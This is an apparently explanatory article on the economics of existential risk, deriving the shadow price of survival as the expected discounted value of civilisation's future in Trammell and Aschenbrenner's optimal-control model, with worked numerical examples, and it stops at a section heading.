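# The shadow price of survival: why saving civilisation is worth the expected discounted value of its future

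## What it means to put a price on survival

In the economics of catastrophic risk, the shadow price of survival measures how much total expected welfare rises, per unit of probability, when civilisation becomes slightly more likely to continue. Safety usually requires a society to give up some consumption, whether it bans a dangerous production process or pays for a system to detect new pandemics. Economists need the shadow price to judge whether the added safety is worth that sacrifice.

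The usual way to study this tradeoff is to imagine a single planner who sets policy for a whole society and tries to maximise the expected sum of its welfare over time. The planner can lower the risk of existential catastrophe by consuming less. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) works out such a model in detail, defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In this model, the price of survival at any date equals the expected discounted value of civilisation's future from that date.

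The definition of catastrophe leaves out some bad outcomes. Aschenbrenner's earlier solo draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), counts a war that permanently returns humanity to the Stone Age, because welfare afterwards would be close enough to zero. It excludes the slow, irreversible spread of global authoritarianism, because people would go on living under it and their welfare would still have to be included in the sum.

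### Risk, welfare and time

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models how a regulator might pace AI development, gives an example. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, but the chance of catastrophe within the year is only about 11 percent, because each month's risk applies only if civilisation has survived the previous months.

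Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the parameters of their simulation so that the human-made hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, which matches a figure Nicholas Stern used in 2007. This is a calibration, because there is no sample of ended civilisations from which to measure the hazard. Natural dangers have a long record, and they cite an estimate based on it that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year.

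The survival probability, S, is the chance, seen from the start, that no catastrophe has happened by date t. It begins at 1 and can only fall. A steady hazard of 0.1 percent a year brings it down to about 90 percent after a century.

Flow utility, u, is welfare per unit of time while civilisation exists. It is zero when existing is no better than not existing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose units of consumption so that consuming 1 gives zero utility. In one of the cases they allow, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so a society that consumes 4 has a flow utility of about 1.4, and one that consumes 0.5 has about −0.7. A planner would gain nothing from prolonging the poorer society unless its conditions were going to improve.

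Survival multiplies utility, so adding a positive constant to utility raises the value of every year civilisation lasts, and with it the price of survival. In many other economic problems, adding a constant changes no decision, so the zero point is arbitrary. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft includes an explicit constant in the utility function to set how good life is relative to death.

Future utility is discounted at a rate ρ. At 2 percent a year, the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, welfare 35 years from now counts for about half as much as the same welfare today, and welfare a century from now counts for about 14 percent as much. The discount may reflect impatience, the chance that an unavoidable natural disaster will end civilisation first, or both. ρ excludes human-made catastrophe because S already accounts for it, and including it in both would discount the future twice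 for the same danger.

### A price without a market

A shadow price is the gain in whatever the decision-maker cares about from one more unit of something scarce. Suppose a bakery runs its only oven all day and turns customers away. If one more hour of oven time would add 30 euros of profit, then the shadow price of an oven hour is 30 euros, whether or not anybody sells oven hours. Survival has no market, but its shadow price can be defined in the same way.

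Unlike oven time, survival lasts. A state variable is a quantity that carries over from one moment to the next and that decisions affect only through its rate of change. The water in a reservoir is one example. The manager decides how far to open the gate, and tomorrow's level depends on today's level and that decision. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of such problems, assigns each state variable a multiplier called the costate, which is the variable's shadow price at each date. For the reservoir, the costate is the value of one more cubic metre of water, which is high before a drought and perhaps zero before a flood.

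Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner chooses only x, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. The only state variable is S, the survival probability. The planner cannot set S directly, but lowering x reduces the hazard, so S falls more slowly. The costate on S is the price the planner uses to value this slower decline.

### One gamble

That price is easiest to see when all the risk comes at once. Suppose civilisation faces a single danger, and its future is worth 100 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't.

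Suppose the future is worth 100 if civilisation survives and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value is then 80 with an 80 percent chance of survival and 81 with an 81 percent chance. The extra percentage point is worth 1, and it would also be worth 1 if the starting point were 30 percent or 95 percent, because the expected value is the probability times 100. A full unit of probability, from no chance of survival to certain survival, is therefore worth 100, which is the value of the future to a civilisation that has survived.

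The price of survival does not depend on the starting odds. If a civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving and its future would be worth 100, its expected value is 80, but the price of survival is still 100, because the price is the value of the future that survival secures.

### The claim and where it comes from

In the full model the danger never arrives all at once. It is spread over time, and welfare arrives bit by bit as well. The counterpart of the 100 is then an integral, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as equation (10) of their December 2024 version:

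$$v_t = \int_t^\infty e^{-\rho(s-t)}\,\frac{S_s}{S_t}\,u(C_s)\,ds$$

Here u(C) is the flow utility from consuming C at a later date s. The fraction in the middle is the probability that civilisation survives to s, given that it has survived to t. The exponential term discounts utility at s back to t. The integral adds up the product of these three terms over all later dates, and v is the value of civilisation.

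Trammell and Aschenbrenner identify this integral with the costate on survival and explain why in a short footnote: "the value of saving the world equals the expected value of the world". The footnote contains the idea, and the formal derivation in their appendix takes some work with the planner's optimality conditions.

The same multiplier has had other names. In the 2019 draft, which writes survival as M, Aschenbrenner calls it the shadow value of "an extra lifetime". His planner's problem has three state variables (survival, the stock of ideas for producing consumption goods and the stock of ideas for producing safety), each with its own costate. The word "lifetime" fits because he maximises the expected lifetime utility of one representative person, who ignores population growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the slides for a conference talk that January,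 calls the integral the "expected continuation value". The slides also put it to its main use, which is to calculate the benefit of a safety measure as the fall in the hazard rate times v.

These works share a title, so a reader looking for the equation can easily open the wrong one. After the 2019 draft, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, issued *Existential Risk and Growth* as a working paper in 2020 and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's joint paper as another in 2024. The model had changed a good deal by then, since technology now grew at a given rate and the planner no longer had to divide scientists and workers between consumption and safety. A further revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) is dated 23 December 2025, and Gan already cites a 2026 version. The public abstract of the December 2025 revision still describes a planner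 whose willingness to pay for safety rises with wealth. It mentions neither the costate nor the integral, so equation (10) and its footnote may or may not remain in the text, and the December 2024 version is the one to cite for both.

### Why the claim is more than a tautology

"The value of the world" could refer to several different numbers, and the integral specifies which one is meant. This gives the footnote content, though it may reasonably seem to state only the obvious point that saving a thing is worth what the thing is worth.

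The 100 in the earlier gamble could be the sum of two parts. Suppose a civilisation that survives the present danger first has a quiet period worth 40. It then faces a later danger, which it has a one-half chance of surviving, and the future after that is worth 120. If all these values are discounted to the moment just after the present danger, the expected value is 40 plus half of 120, which is 100.

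The ratio of survival probabilities in the integral adjusts the price of survival for every risk after t and for none before it. A price of 160, the value of everything that could lie ahead, is too high because escaping the present danger does nothing about the later one. The world's expected value before the gamble, which is 80 when the odds of survival are 80 percent, is too low because it reduces the value of escaping a danger by the chance of not escaping it.

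The date matters for the same reason. Once civilisation has survived the later danger as well, its future is worth at least 120, and more if that moment is far enough away for discounting to have reduced the figure. The price of survival therefore changes over time, and a planner who kept using the number calculated at the start would misjudge the value of safety later on.

The integral measures utility, discounted to date t, per unit of probability. A full unit is the difference between certain extinction and certain survival. No real policy offers that much, so in practice one works with small fractions of v. If flow utility stayed at its present level forever, the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year and the discount rate were 2 percent, the integral would equal the present year's welfare divided by 0.021, or about 48 years of welfare at today's level. One percentage point of survival probability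 would be worth a hundredth of that, or a little under half a year of welfare at today's level.

With a discount rate of zero, the same calculation gives a value of 1,000 years, so a percentage point of survival probability is worth ten years. At the 2 percent rate, permanently eliminating the human-made hazard raises the value only from 48 years to 50. Two people can therefore agree that the price of survival is the value of the future and still differ by a factor of about twenty over that value because they use different discount rates. The identity cannot settle which rate is right.

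The discount rate also partly reflects whose welfare counts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their objective can describe either a fixed population or a growing one in which the planner adds up everybody's welfare. The second reading requires the underlying discount rate to be higher by the rate of population growth. Aschenbrenner similarly noted in 2019 that accounting for population growth would amount to lowering ρ. The same formula can therefore give a price for one representative person or for all future people, depending on the numbers used.

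These models treat the hazard as known, so surviving a danger reveals nothing about what kind of world this is. In reality it might, and Trammell (2018) calls this the "which world gets saved" problem. If an effort to prevent a nuclear war succeeds, the war must have been a serious possibility, and a world in which that is so may be prone to violence and have worse prospects than the average world. The calculation would then need the value of the future that follows when that particular danger is averted, which could be quite different from the value of the future in general.

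## Writing the problem down with survival as a state variable

Nobody knows whether or when a catastrophe will come, so a planner comparing two policies has to add up welfare over a period of unknown length. A little algebra replaces the unknown date with the survival probability S, which makes the problem deterministic.

### From a random date to a weighted sum

Let T be the date of the catastrophe. For a given T, discounted welfare is the integral of e^(−ρt)u(C) from 0 to T, and the planner wants to maximise its expected value. The awkward feature is that the random quantity sits in the upper limit of the integral. To get it out of there, de Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, use an indicator function, which equals 1 before the event and 0 after it:

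$$E\int_0^T e^{-\rho t}u(C_t)\,dt \;=\; E\int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}(T>t)\,e^{-\rho t}u(C_t)\,dt \;=\; \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,S_t\,u(C_t)\,dt$$

The integral can run to infinity because the indicator makes dates after T contribute nothing. The last step swaps the expectation and the integral, which is valid as long as discounted utility adds up to a finite amount. At any fixed date t, only the indicator is random, and its average is S, the probability that T lies beyond t.

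A small example shows why the swap changes nothing. Suppose a civilisation enjoys 10 units of welfare a year and will last one, two or three years with equal probability. Without discounting, its total welfare will be 10, 20 or 30, so the average is 20. We can also add up the expected welfare from each year. The first year is certain and contributes 10. The civilisation has a two-thirds chance of surviving into the second year, which contributes 6.7, and a one-third chance of surviving into the third, which contributes 3.3. The sum is again 20.

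The integral can also be derived by averaging over the possible end dates and then integrating by parts. Wrzaczek, Kuhn and Frankovic (2019) state this method for random switches in general in *Using Age Structure for a Multi-stage Optimal Control Model*. They assume that the welfare accumulated so far, multiplied by the survival probability, shrinks to zero in the long run. This is reasonable for a machine that must eventually break down. But if a civilisation has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe, S levels off above zero and the assumption fails. The survival-weighted integral is still correct, because the indicator stays at 1 forever when T is infinite.

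The planner also needs to know how S moves. Over a short interval of length Δ, a civilisation that has survived so far ends with probability δΔ, where δ is the hazard rate. Survival probability therefore falls by δSΔ, and letting the interval shrink gives

$$\frac{dS_t}{dt} = -\delta_t S_t, \qquad S_0 = 1.$$

This equation makes S a state variable. Its level at date t depends on every hazard up to t, so taking more risk in one decade lowers the weight on all later welfare. The planner therefore cannot choose each year's consumption in isolation.

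The problem is deterministic even though the disaster is random, because S is the probability, judged from the start, that civilisation still exists at date t. At date t itself, civilisation either exists or doesn't, so nobody ever observes an S of 0.9. The planner loses nothing by fixing the whole plan in advance, because in this model the planner can later learn only that the catastrophe has happened, and after that there is nothing left to decide.

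The level of S doesn't affect what the planner should do next, either. Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, point out that the accumulated hazard multiplies everything from date t onward by the same number. A planner with given technology and resources therefore faces the same choices at date t whether the preceding century was dangerous or safe.

### Why the hazard looks like a discount rate

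Written out in full, the weight on utility at date t is

$$e^{-\rho t}S_t = \exp\left(-\int_0^t(\rho+\delta_s)\,ds\right).$$

The hazard rate is added to the discount rate because both reduce the weight on future welfare. Welfare a year from now counts for less because the planner cares less about later welfare and because civilisation may not survive until then.

If the hazard is a constant that no policy can change, the resemblance is complete. De Zeeuw and Zemel find that when the event destroys all value, a constant hazard makes it optimal to pollute *more* than in a world without the danger. Restraint can't reduce the risk, and the future it would benefit is less likely to happen.

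Once policy affects the hazard, Tsur and Zemel distinguish two opposing effects. A higher hazard makes the planner more impatient, which favours using up the environment now. But the hazard also depends on the planner's actions, which favours restraint because restraint can reduce the hazard. Which effect is stronger depends on how steeply the hazard responds to the state of the environment, compared with ρ plus the hazard. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's equations, the term that favours restraint is the marginal hazard multiplied by the value of carrying on.

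This is why a modeller shouldn't just add a guess about existential risk to ρ. The model would then weight the future correctly for one particular policy, but it couldn't show what a safer policy would gain.

### Machines, mines and lakes

Wrzaczek and colleagues trace the method to two sources. One is Yaari's model of a person who has to spread his consumption over a life of unknown length. The other is Kamien and Schwartz's 1971 paper, *Optimal Maintenance and Sale Age for a Machine Subject to Failure*. Its model is closer to the existential risk model because the decision-maker can reduce the hazard.

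Kamien and Schwartz's machine produces output of constant value until it fails, and a failed machine is good only for scrap. Its natural failure rate rises with age. The owner chooses how much preventive maintenance to carry out, and also when to sell the machine if it still works. The novelty was to separate the natural failure rate from the actual one, which depends on maintenance. Dogramaci and Fraiman (2004), in *Replacement Decisions with Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, restate the model in equations. They use the probability of failure, F, as the state variable. With h for the natural failure rate and m for maintenance effort between 0 and 1, it follows

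$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (1-m)\,h\,(1-F).$$

Since S is 1 − F, this is the survival equation from above with a hazard of (1 − m)h, which falls from the natural rate h with no maintenance to zero with full maintenance. On the planned sale date, the shadow price of failure probability is minus the discounted resale value of a working machine, because the owner loses that value if the machine has failed by then.

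The optimal maintenance effort never rises as the machine ages, but spending on it may, because the same effort costs more when the natural failure rate is higher.

A later paper, *The Machine Maintenance and Sale Age Model of Kamien and Schwartz Revisited*, checks the conversion of the random problem into a deterministic one by modelling the breakdown explicitly as a random event. While the machine runs, the best decisions match Kamien and Schwartz's deterministic solution. The paper also covers extensions that can't be converted this way, so the equivalence holds for this class of problems but not for random events in general.

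Dogramaci and Fraiman read the expected value as the average profit per machine over many independent repetitions, and a firm with a thousand machines will come close to that average. This reading doesn't carry over to civilisation, because its future happens only once. Maximising expected welfare may still be the right aim, but the argument for it has to come from decision theory.

Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, modelled catastrophe at the scale of a society, defining it as an event that reduces consumption to zero. The better-known half of the paper is about pollution, with radioactive waste from nuclear power as the main example. Society chooses how much to consume and how much to spend on cleaning up. Catastrophe strikes whenever the stock of waste exceeds a critical level, which is random and drawn afresh at every moment. Expected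 utility at each date is again utility times a probability. But this catastrophe is temporary. When the stock falls below the critical level, consumption resumes, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe can rise again, whereas S can never rise.

In the irreversible case in Cropper's paper, society mines a resource of unknown size that has no substitute, and once the resource runs out, utility stays at zero forever. The probability that some is left can only fall as extraction continues, so it is a true survival probability, and society controls the speed of extraction. Uncertainty can reverse the standard advice that, with a known stock and a positive discount rate, consumption of the resource should decline over time. When the stock is unknown, it may be optimal for consumption to rise, and society may also deplete the resource faster than it would if it knew the reserves.

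Later models of environmental regime shifts also have a random date, but the event is milder. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the event ends a period of low pollution damage, as when a lake suddenly turns murky, and society controls its emissions before and after. Their objective includes an extra term for the value that remains after the shift, which is zero when nothing of value remains. In Tsur and Zemel's model, the manager of a natural resource controls the rate of exploitation, and the hazard depends on how much of the resource is left. In one example, the event leaves society with just enough income for subsistence, which they count as zero utility. Apart from the one-off penalty they add, this is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's existential case, in which civilisation itself ends and the planner controls the consumed share x.

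### Discounting, the zero point and whose welfare counts

The integral is easy to write down, but three of its ingredients are choices on which economists and philosophers disagree.

The discount rate ρ can include natural risk. A danger that no policy can affect multiplies the weight on each date by the same factor under every plan, so including it in ρ doesn't distort comparisons between plans. This risk is tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take an upper bound of one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.0001 percent, from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. A ρ of 2 percent is therefore almost entirely pure time preference, and defending it means defending the view that later welfare matters less because it is later. Macroeconomists commonly use such rates, but philosophers including Parfit, Ord and MacAskill have argued for much lower ones.

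If the discount rate ρ is exactly zero and civilisation has any chance of lasting forever at a decent standard of living, expected welfare is infinite, and the planner cannot rank policies by comparing totals. When utility can grow without limit, even a positive rate may be too low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then require ρ to exceed the rate at which utility would grow if consumption rose as fast as a constant hazard allows.

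Cropper sets the zero point of utility at zero consumption, which makes every existence above starvation worth prolonging. This doesn't work with some common utility functions, in which utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the zero point at a consumption of 1, which avoids the problem, and assume that potential consumption starts above that level.

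In Tsur and Zemel's numerical example, the value of survival depends heavily on the subsistence level, the consumption at which utility is zero. They set total income to 1 and the subsistence level to 0.05, and with their utility function a society that consumes all its income has a utility of 19. With a subsistence level of 0.1, its utility would be 9, so each year of survival would be worth less than half as much even though the society was no poorer. Evidence on how much people pay to avoid risks of death can help to locate the zero point for people alive today, but it can't easily show what a planner should count as a life worth living for somebody in the distant future.

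Population enters through the discount rate. Suppose the number of people grows at rate n and the planner is a total utilitarian, who adds up everybody's welfare. If u is the welfare of one person and r is the rate of pure time preference plus natural risk, welfare at date t has the weight

$$e^{nt}\,e^{-rt} = e^{-(r-n)t}.$$

The planner behaves like one who cares about a single representative household and discounts at r − n, which is the ρ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations. With r at 3 percent and population growth n at 1 percent, this effective rate is 2 percent.

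An advantage of the representative household approach is that it requires no view about the value of creating additional people. Total utilitarianism fits better with the view that extinction is bad because of everyone who would never live. But subtracting n from r works only while n is constant, and demographers expect population growth to slow sharply over this century. If growth stopped, the effective rate would return to r. The subtraction also assumes that the hazard depends on technology and the share consumed. If the hazard depended on total output, a growing population would increase it as well as the number of people whose welfare counts.

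### What the hazard depends on

Cropper's mine differs from Tsur and Zemel's fragile ecosystems in a way that matters for technology. The amount of ore in the ground is fixed but unknown, so the hazard drops to zero as soon as extraction stops. An ecosystem weakened by exploitation can still collapse after exploitation stops, because the trigger is a chance event such as a drought.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise divide existential risk into state risk and transition risk. State risk, such as the danger from nuclear arsenals, depends on a society's level of technology. Transition risk depends on how fast the society develops new technology, which they illustrate with Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn, some of which may be destructive. If a society stops developing technology, state risk persists and makes catastrophe certain in the long run, whereas under pure transition risk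 the society would be safe. Both cases use the same equation for S, with different formulas for δ.

For state risk they use

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}x_t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1.$$

A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and x is the share it does consume. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. The exponents are elasticities, so a 1 percent rise in A raises the hazard by about α percent, and a 1 percent cut in x lowers it by about β percent.

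Requiring α to be positive concedes to pessimists that technology makes the world more dangerous when policy doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support this assumption with history. Three hundred years ago, nobody gave up any consumption to prevent human-made extinction, since hardly anyone had the concept. Ord estimates that by 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, not counting the cost of regulation or work with mixed motives. So if the hazard has risen over those centuries, less effort on safety can't be the cause, and technology is the most obvious explanation.

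The condition that β exceeds α is about whether safety is affordable. Consumption C equals A times x, so the hazard can also be written as

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta A_t^{\alpha-\beta}C_t^{\beta}.$$

If consumption stays fixed while technology improves, the hazard falls when β is larger than α, because society can put all of its new capacity into safety and more than offset the added risk. With α at 1 and β at 2, the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, doubling A doubles the hazard if society consumes the same share, but halves it if society consumes the same amount. If β were no larger than α, the only way to avoid eventual catastrophe would be to let consumption shrink towards zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

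Because β exceeds 1, safety has diminishing returns. When β is 2, giving up the first tenth of potential consumption removes 19 percent of the original hazard, and giving up the second tenth removes another 17 percent. This seems plausible, since society would take the cheapest precautions first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite in support Shulman and Thornley's estimates of the cost-effectiveness of reducing existential risk.

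### How utility rises with consumption

The remaining piece is the utility function:

$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma>0,\ \gamma\neq1),\qquad u(C)=\log C\quad(\gamma=1).$$

Subtracting 1 in the numerator makes utility zero when consumption is 1. The parameter γ sets the curvature of the utility function. Marginal utility is C^(−γ), so a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of a further unit by about γ percent, whether the society is rich or poor.

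If γ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1), which is 2 when γ is 1.5. At that γ, a society that consumes 4 has a utility of 1 and one that consumes 100 has a utility of 1.8, so the richer society already has most of the utility that consumption can provide. When utility has a ceiling, the future is valuable mainly because it is long. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and an immensely rich century in the distant future could be worth far more than the present one.

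Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies in support of a γ above 1. The ceiling depends on the same exponent holding for a society a hundred times richer. How people behave at today's incomes is decent evidence about today's trade-offs, but weak evidence for that extrapolation.

The hazard function is less well supported. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft gave it constant exponents on the output of consumption goods and of safety goods, and one objection was that very little evidence supports this form. The true hazard probably depends on which technologies arrive, in what order, and how stable the institutions that handle them are. The exponents could also change over time. If safety measures are weak now but become powerful later, an analyst who measured the exponents today would wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. Society could also change the exponents deliberately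 by shifting consumption towards goods that rely on safer technologies.

This is a good objection to any forecast of the hazard that relies on particular values of α and β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer it in the 2024 version of the model, where they derive more general results in an appendix without assuming these functional forms. The objection does not apply to the survival-weighted integral, which requires a hazard rate δ at each date and a way for policy to change it, but no particular formula for δ.

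## Deriving the shadow price of survival

The survival-weighted objective and the law of motion for S determine the price of survival. They give a differential equation for the price. This equation has many solutions, and a condition on the distant future determines which is correct.

### An equation for the price

What the planner decides at date t affects welfare in two ways. It determines how much utility people get now, and it determines how fast the survival probability falls. The Hamiltonian combines the two by valuing the fall in S at its shadow price v:

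$$H = S\,u(C) - v\,\delta S.$$

Survival probability falls at the rate δS, and each unit lost reduces value by v. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a term for the constraint that society can't consume more than its whole potential, but this term doesn't contain S, so it doesn't affect the derivation.

Now suppose the planner has one extra unit of survival probability for a short interval of length Δ. Over the interval the unit yields (∂H/∂S)Δ. At the end the planner still has it, at a price that has moved to v + (dv/dt)Δ and that counts for slightly less because of discounting. If v was the right price at the start, it must equal the yield plus the discounted price at the end. Leaving out terms in Δ², this means

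$$v = \frac{\partial H}{\partial S}\Delta + v + \frac{dv}{dt}\Delta - \rho v\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \rho v - \frac{\partial H}{\partial S}.$$

The second equation is the general rule for a costate in a discounted problem. Here ∂H/∂S is u − vδ, because an extra unit of survival probability yields utility but also wears away at the hazard rate. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (\rho+\delta)\,v - u(C).$$

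As time passes, the shadow price falls by the utility people have just enjoyed, because that utility is no longer in the future. The value of the remaining future grows at the rate ρ + δ, because that future is closer and civilisation has survived some of the danger before it.

The derivation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's appendix has a slip in one intermediate step. It subtracts v times dS/dt where it should add vδ. Since dS/dt is −δS, the two agree only when S is 1. Their final equation is correct.

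### The constant case

If utility and the hazard never change, a constant price solves the equation. Setting dv/dt to zero gives

$$v = \frac{u}{\rho+\delta}.$$

With a utility of 1 and a discount rate of 0.02, the price is 47.6 when the hazard is 0.001 and 33.3 when it is 0.01. This tenfold increase in the hazard lowers the price by only 30 percent because discounting has already removed most of the value of the distant future that the higher hazard threatens. For a more patient planner with a discount rate of 0.001, the same increase lowers the price by 82 percent, from 500 to 90.9.

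The formula is easy to misuse because it assumes that today's hazard will last forever. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 for the next fifty years and zero after that, with ρ still at 0.02. The fifty dangerous years contribute 25.9 to the price. If civilisation survives them, its future from then on will be worth 50, which discounting and the risk of extinction reduce to 11.2 today. The price is therefore 37.1, about a tenth higher than the constant-hazard formula gives.

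### Why most solutions are bubbles

Even in the constant case, the constant price isn't the only solution to the differential equation. With a hazard of 0.001, if the price starts at 48.6 instead of 47.6, the excess grows at 2.1 percent a year, so the price is 55.8 after a century and about 592 after three. The welfare ahead is worth 47.6 throughout. Each year's price looks reasonable given the next year's price, but no future utility justifies the excess. If the price starts at 46.6, it reaches zero after 184 years and then turns negative, although every year of survival brings a utility of 1.

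To see what rules these paths out in general, multiply the price by its weight in the planner's objective and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-\rho t}S_t v_t\right) = e^{-\rho t}S_t\left(\frac{dv_t}{dt}-\rho v_t-\delta_t v_t\right) = -e^{-\rho t}S_t\,u(C_t).$$

The last step uses the equation for dv/dt. Integrating from t to some later date T, and dividing by the weight at t, gives

$$v_t = \int_t^T e^{-\rho(s-t)}\frac{S_s}{S_t}u(C_s)\,ds \;+\; e^{-\rho(T-t)}\frac{S_T}{S_t}\,v_T.$$

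The price today is the expected discounted welfare up to T plus the price at T, discounted and weighted by the probability of surviving until then. This holds for every solution of the differential equation, including the bubbles. If a solution exceeds the integral over the whole future by some amount at date 0, that excess grows at the rate ρ + δ. Discounting and the falling survival probability exactly offset this growth, so the last term does not shrink to zero, however late T is.

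The transversality condition requires that it does fade:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} e^{-\rho T}S_T v_T = 0.$$

This forces the excess to be zero. Letting T go to infinity then leaves

$$v_t=\int_t^\infty e^{-\rho(s-t)}\,\frac{S_s}{S_t}\,u(C_s)\,ds,$$

which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation (10).

The same result follows without imposing a condition at infinity if the planner counts welfare only up to date T. Survival at T is then worth nothing to the planner, so the last term is zero. In the constant case with a hazard of 0.001, the price at date 0 is 31.0 if the planner counts the next 50 years, 41.8 for 100 years and 46.9 for 200. It approaches 47.6 as T increases, and it contains no bubble for any T.

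Belyakov (2019), in *On a sufficient condition for infinite horizon optimal control problems*, uses prices of this kind, which are zero at the horizon T, and doesn't require them to converge as T increases. In one of his examples, the planner adds up a quantity over time without discounting, so the price of one more unit is the time left until T. That price grows without limit as T increases, but increasing the quantity as fast as possible is still optimal in the overtaking sense, which roughly means that the plan's running total eventually matches or exceeds that of any rival plan and never falls behind again. Overtaking comparisons may also let a planner with a zero discount rate rank some policies, even when expected welfare is infinite.

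### Marginal and average value

Dynamic programming reaches the same price without a costate. Let V be the most welfare that the planner can still expect from date t onward, discounted to t, when the survival probability is S. A higher S raises the weight on every later date in the same proportion and changes no decision, so

$$V(S,t) = S\,v_t.$$

For a given date, the graph of V against S is a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the marginal value of survival probability, which for such a line equals the average value, V/S. This is why the marginal value can be as large as the value of civilisation's whole future.

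Most state variables don't behave like this. Belyakov also works through a standard model of investment, in which an extra unit of installed capital is worth its future marginal products, discounted at the interest rate plus the depreciation rate. Depreciation adds to the discount rate there, as the hazard does here. But a firm's production function is concave, so each extra machine adds less output than the last, and the marginal value of capital usually differs from its average value. The survival probability has constant returns, as in the single gamble.

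The planner's best value must also satisfy the standard equation of dynamic programming,

$$\rho V = \max_x\left\{S\,u(C)-\delta S\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial S}\right\}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}.$$

Replacing V with Sv makes every term proportional to S. Dividing by S and rearranging gives the equation for dv/dt, with consumption and the hazard at their optimal values. The transversality condition is still needed, because the dynamic programming equation also has bubble solutions. Sagara (2009), in *Value Functions and Transversality Conditions for Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control Problems*, studies the general connection between the two methods, including for problems that lack the usual convexity.

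### Survival as an asset that can default

The equation for the price also has a financial reading. Imagine a share that pays a dividend of u each year while civilisation exists and becomes worthless in a catastrophe. An investor who requires a return of ρ will pay v for it if

$$\rho v = u + \frac{dv}{dt} - \delta v.$$

The required return equals the dividend plus the capital gain, minus the expected loss from default. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft gives the equation in this form, divided by v. In the constant case with a hazard of 0.001, the share costs 47.6 and pays 1 a year. The expected default loss is 0.048 a year, which leaves a return of 0.952, or 2 percent of the price.

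The capital gain matters when the future will be better than the present. Suppose a society's utility will be −0.2 for twenty years and 1 ever after, with ρ at 0.02 and the hazard at 0.001. Its dividend is negative today, but the price of its survival is 28.0 because the good years outweigh the bad ones. The price initially rises by about 0.8 a year as the good years get closer. A planner who looked only at current utility would wrongly conclude that this society was not worth saving.

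Writing g for the growth rate of the price and solving for v gives

$$v = \frac{u}{\rho+\delta-g}.$$

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this version to work out how the hazard behaves in the long run. If utility grows by 1 percent a year forever, so does the price. In the example with a utility of 1 and a hazard of 0.001, this growth makes the price 90.9, compared with 47.6 if utility stays constant.

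The 2019 draft contains a similar formula with the signs of δ and g reversed. This conflicts with the draft's own asset equation, which is correct. With a constant price and a hazard of 0.01, the reversed formula gives 100 instead of 33.3. It also implies that a more dangerous world has a more valuable future.

No market sets the return in this comparison, and u is measured in utility, so it already reflects the planner's aversion to risky consumption. An investor in a real share might demand an extra return for bearing risk, but adding such a premium to ρ would count the planner's aversion twice.

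### The price under a bad policy

Textbook methods separate valuing the state from choosing the policy. The University of Oslo's *Essentials of optimal control theory in ECON 4140* (2019) first finds the control that maximises the Hamiltonian for any given state and costate. The costate must then satisfy its differential equation and transversality condition, evaluated at the optimum.

The valuation equation for survival holds whether or not the policy is optimal. For any path of consumption and hazard fixed in advance, we can define v as the integral of expected discounted utility along it. As t moves forward, the integral loses the utility of the moment that has just passed, and the value of everything later rises at the rate ρ + δ. This gives the same equation for dv/dt. The integral is also the marginal value of survival under that policy, since an extra unit of S at date t raises all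 later survival probabilities in proportion.

Suppose a careless society has a utility of 1 and a hazard of 0.01, while a careful one accepts a utility of 0.95 in return for a hazard of 0.001. With a discount rate of 0.02, survival is worth 33.3 to the careless society and 45.2 to the careful one. If the careless society's policy otherwise stays the same, a one-off measure that raises its chance of surviving this year by one percentage point is worth 0.33. An adviser who used the careful society's price would overstate the benefit by more than a third, because the careless society is more likely to destroy itself later.

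The condition on the control shows whether a policy is good, which the integral can't. It compares the utility from consuming a little more with v times the resulting increase in the hazard.

An optimal policy must satisfy both conditions at once. The price depends on future consumption and risk, and the best choices of consumption and risk depend on the price. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that some path satisfies both conditions. They choose a trial value for the price at date 0 and use the equations to derive the rest of the path. If the trial value is low enough, the path delivers more welfare than the price implied, and if it is above any welfare society could achieve, the path delivers less. Because the path's welfare changes continuously with the trial value, some value in between must equal the welfare its path delivers.

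### Whether the conditions are enough

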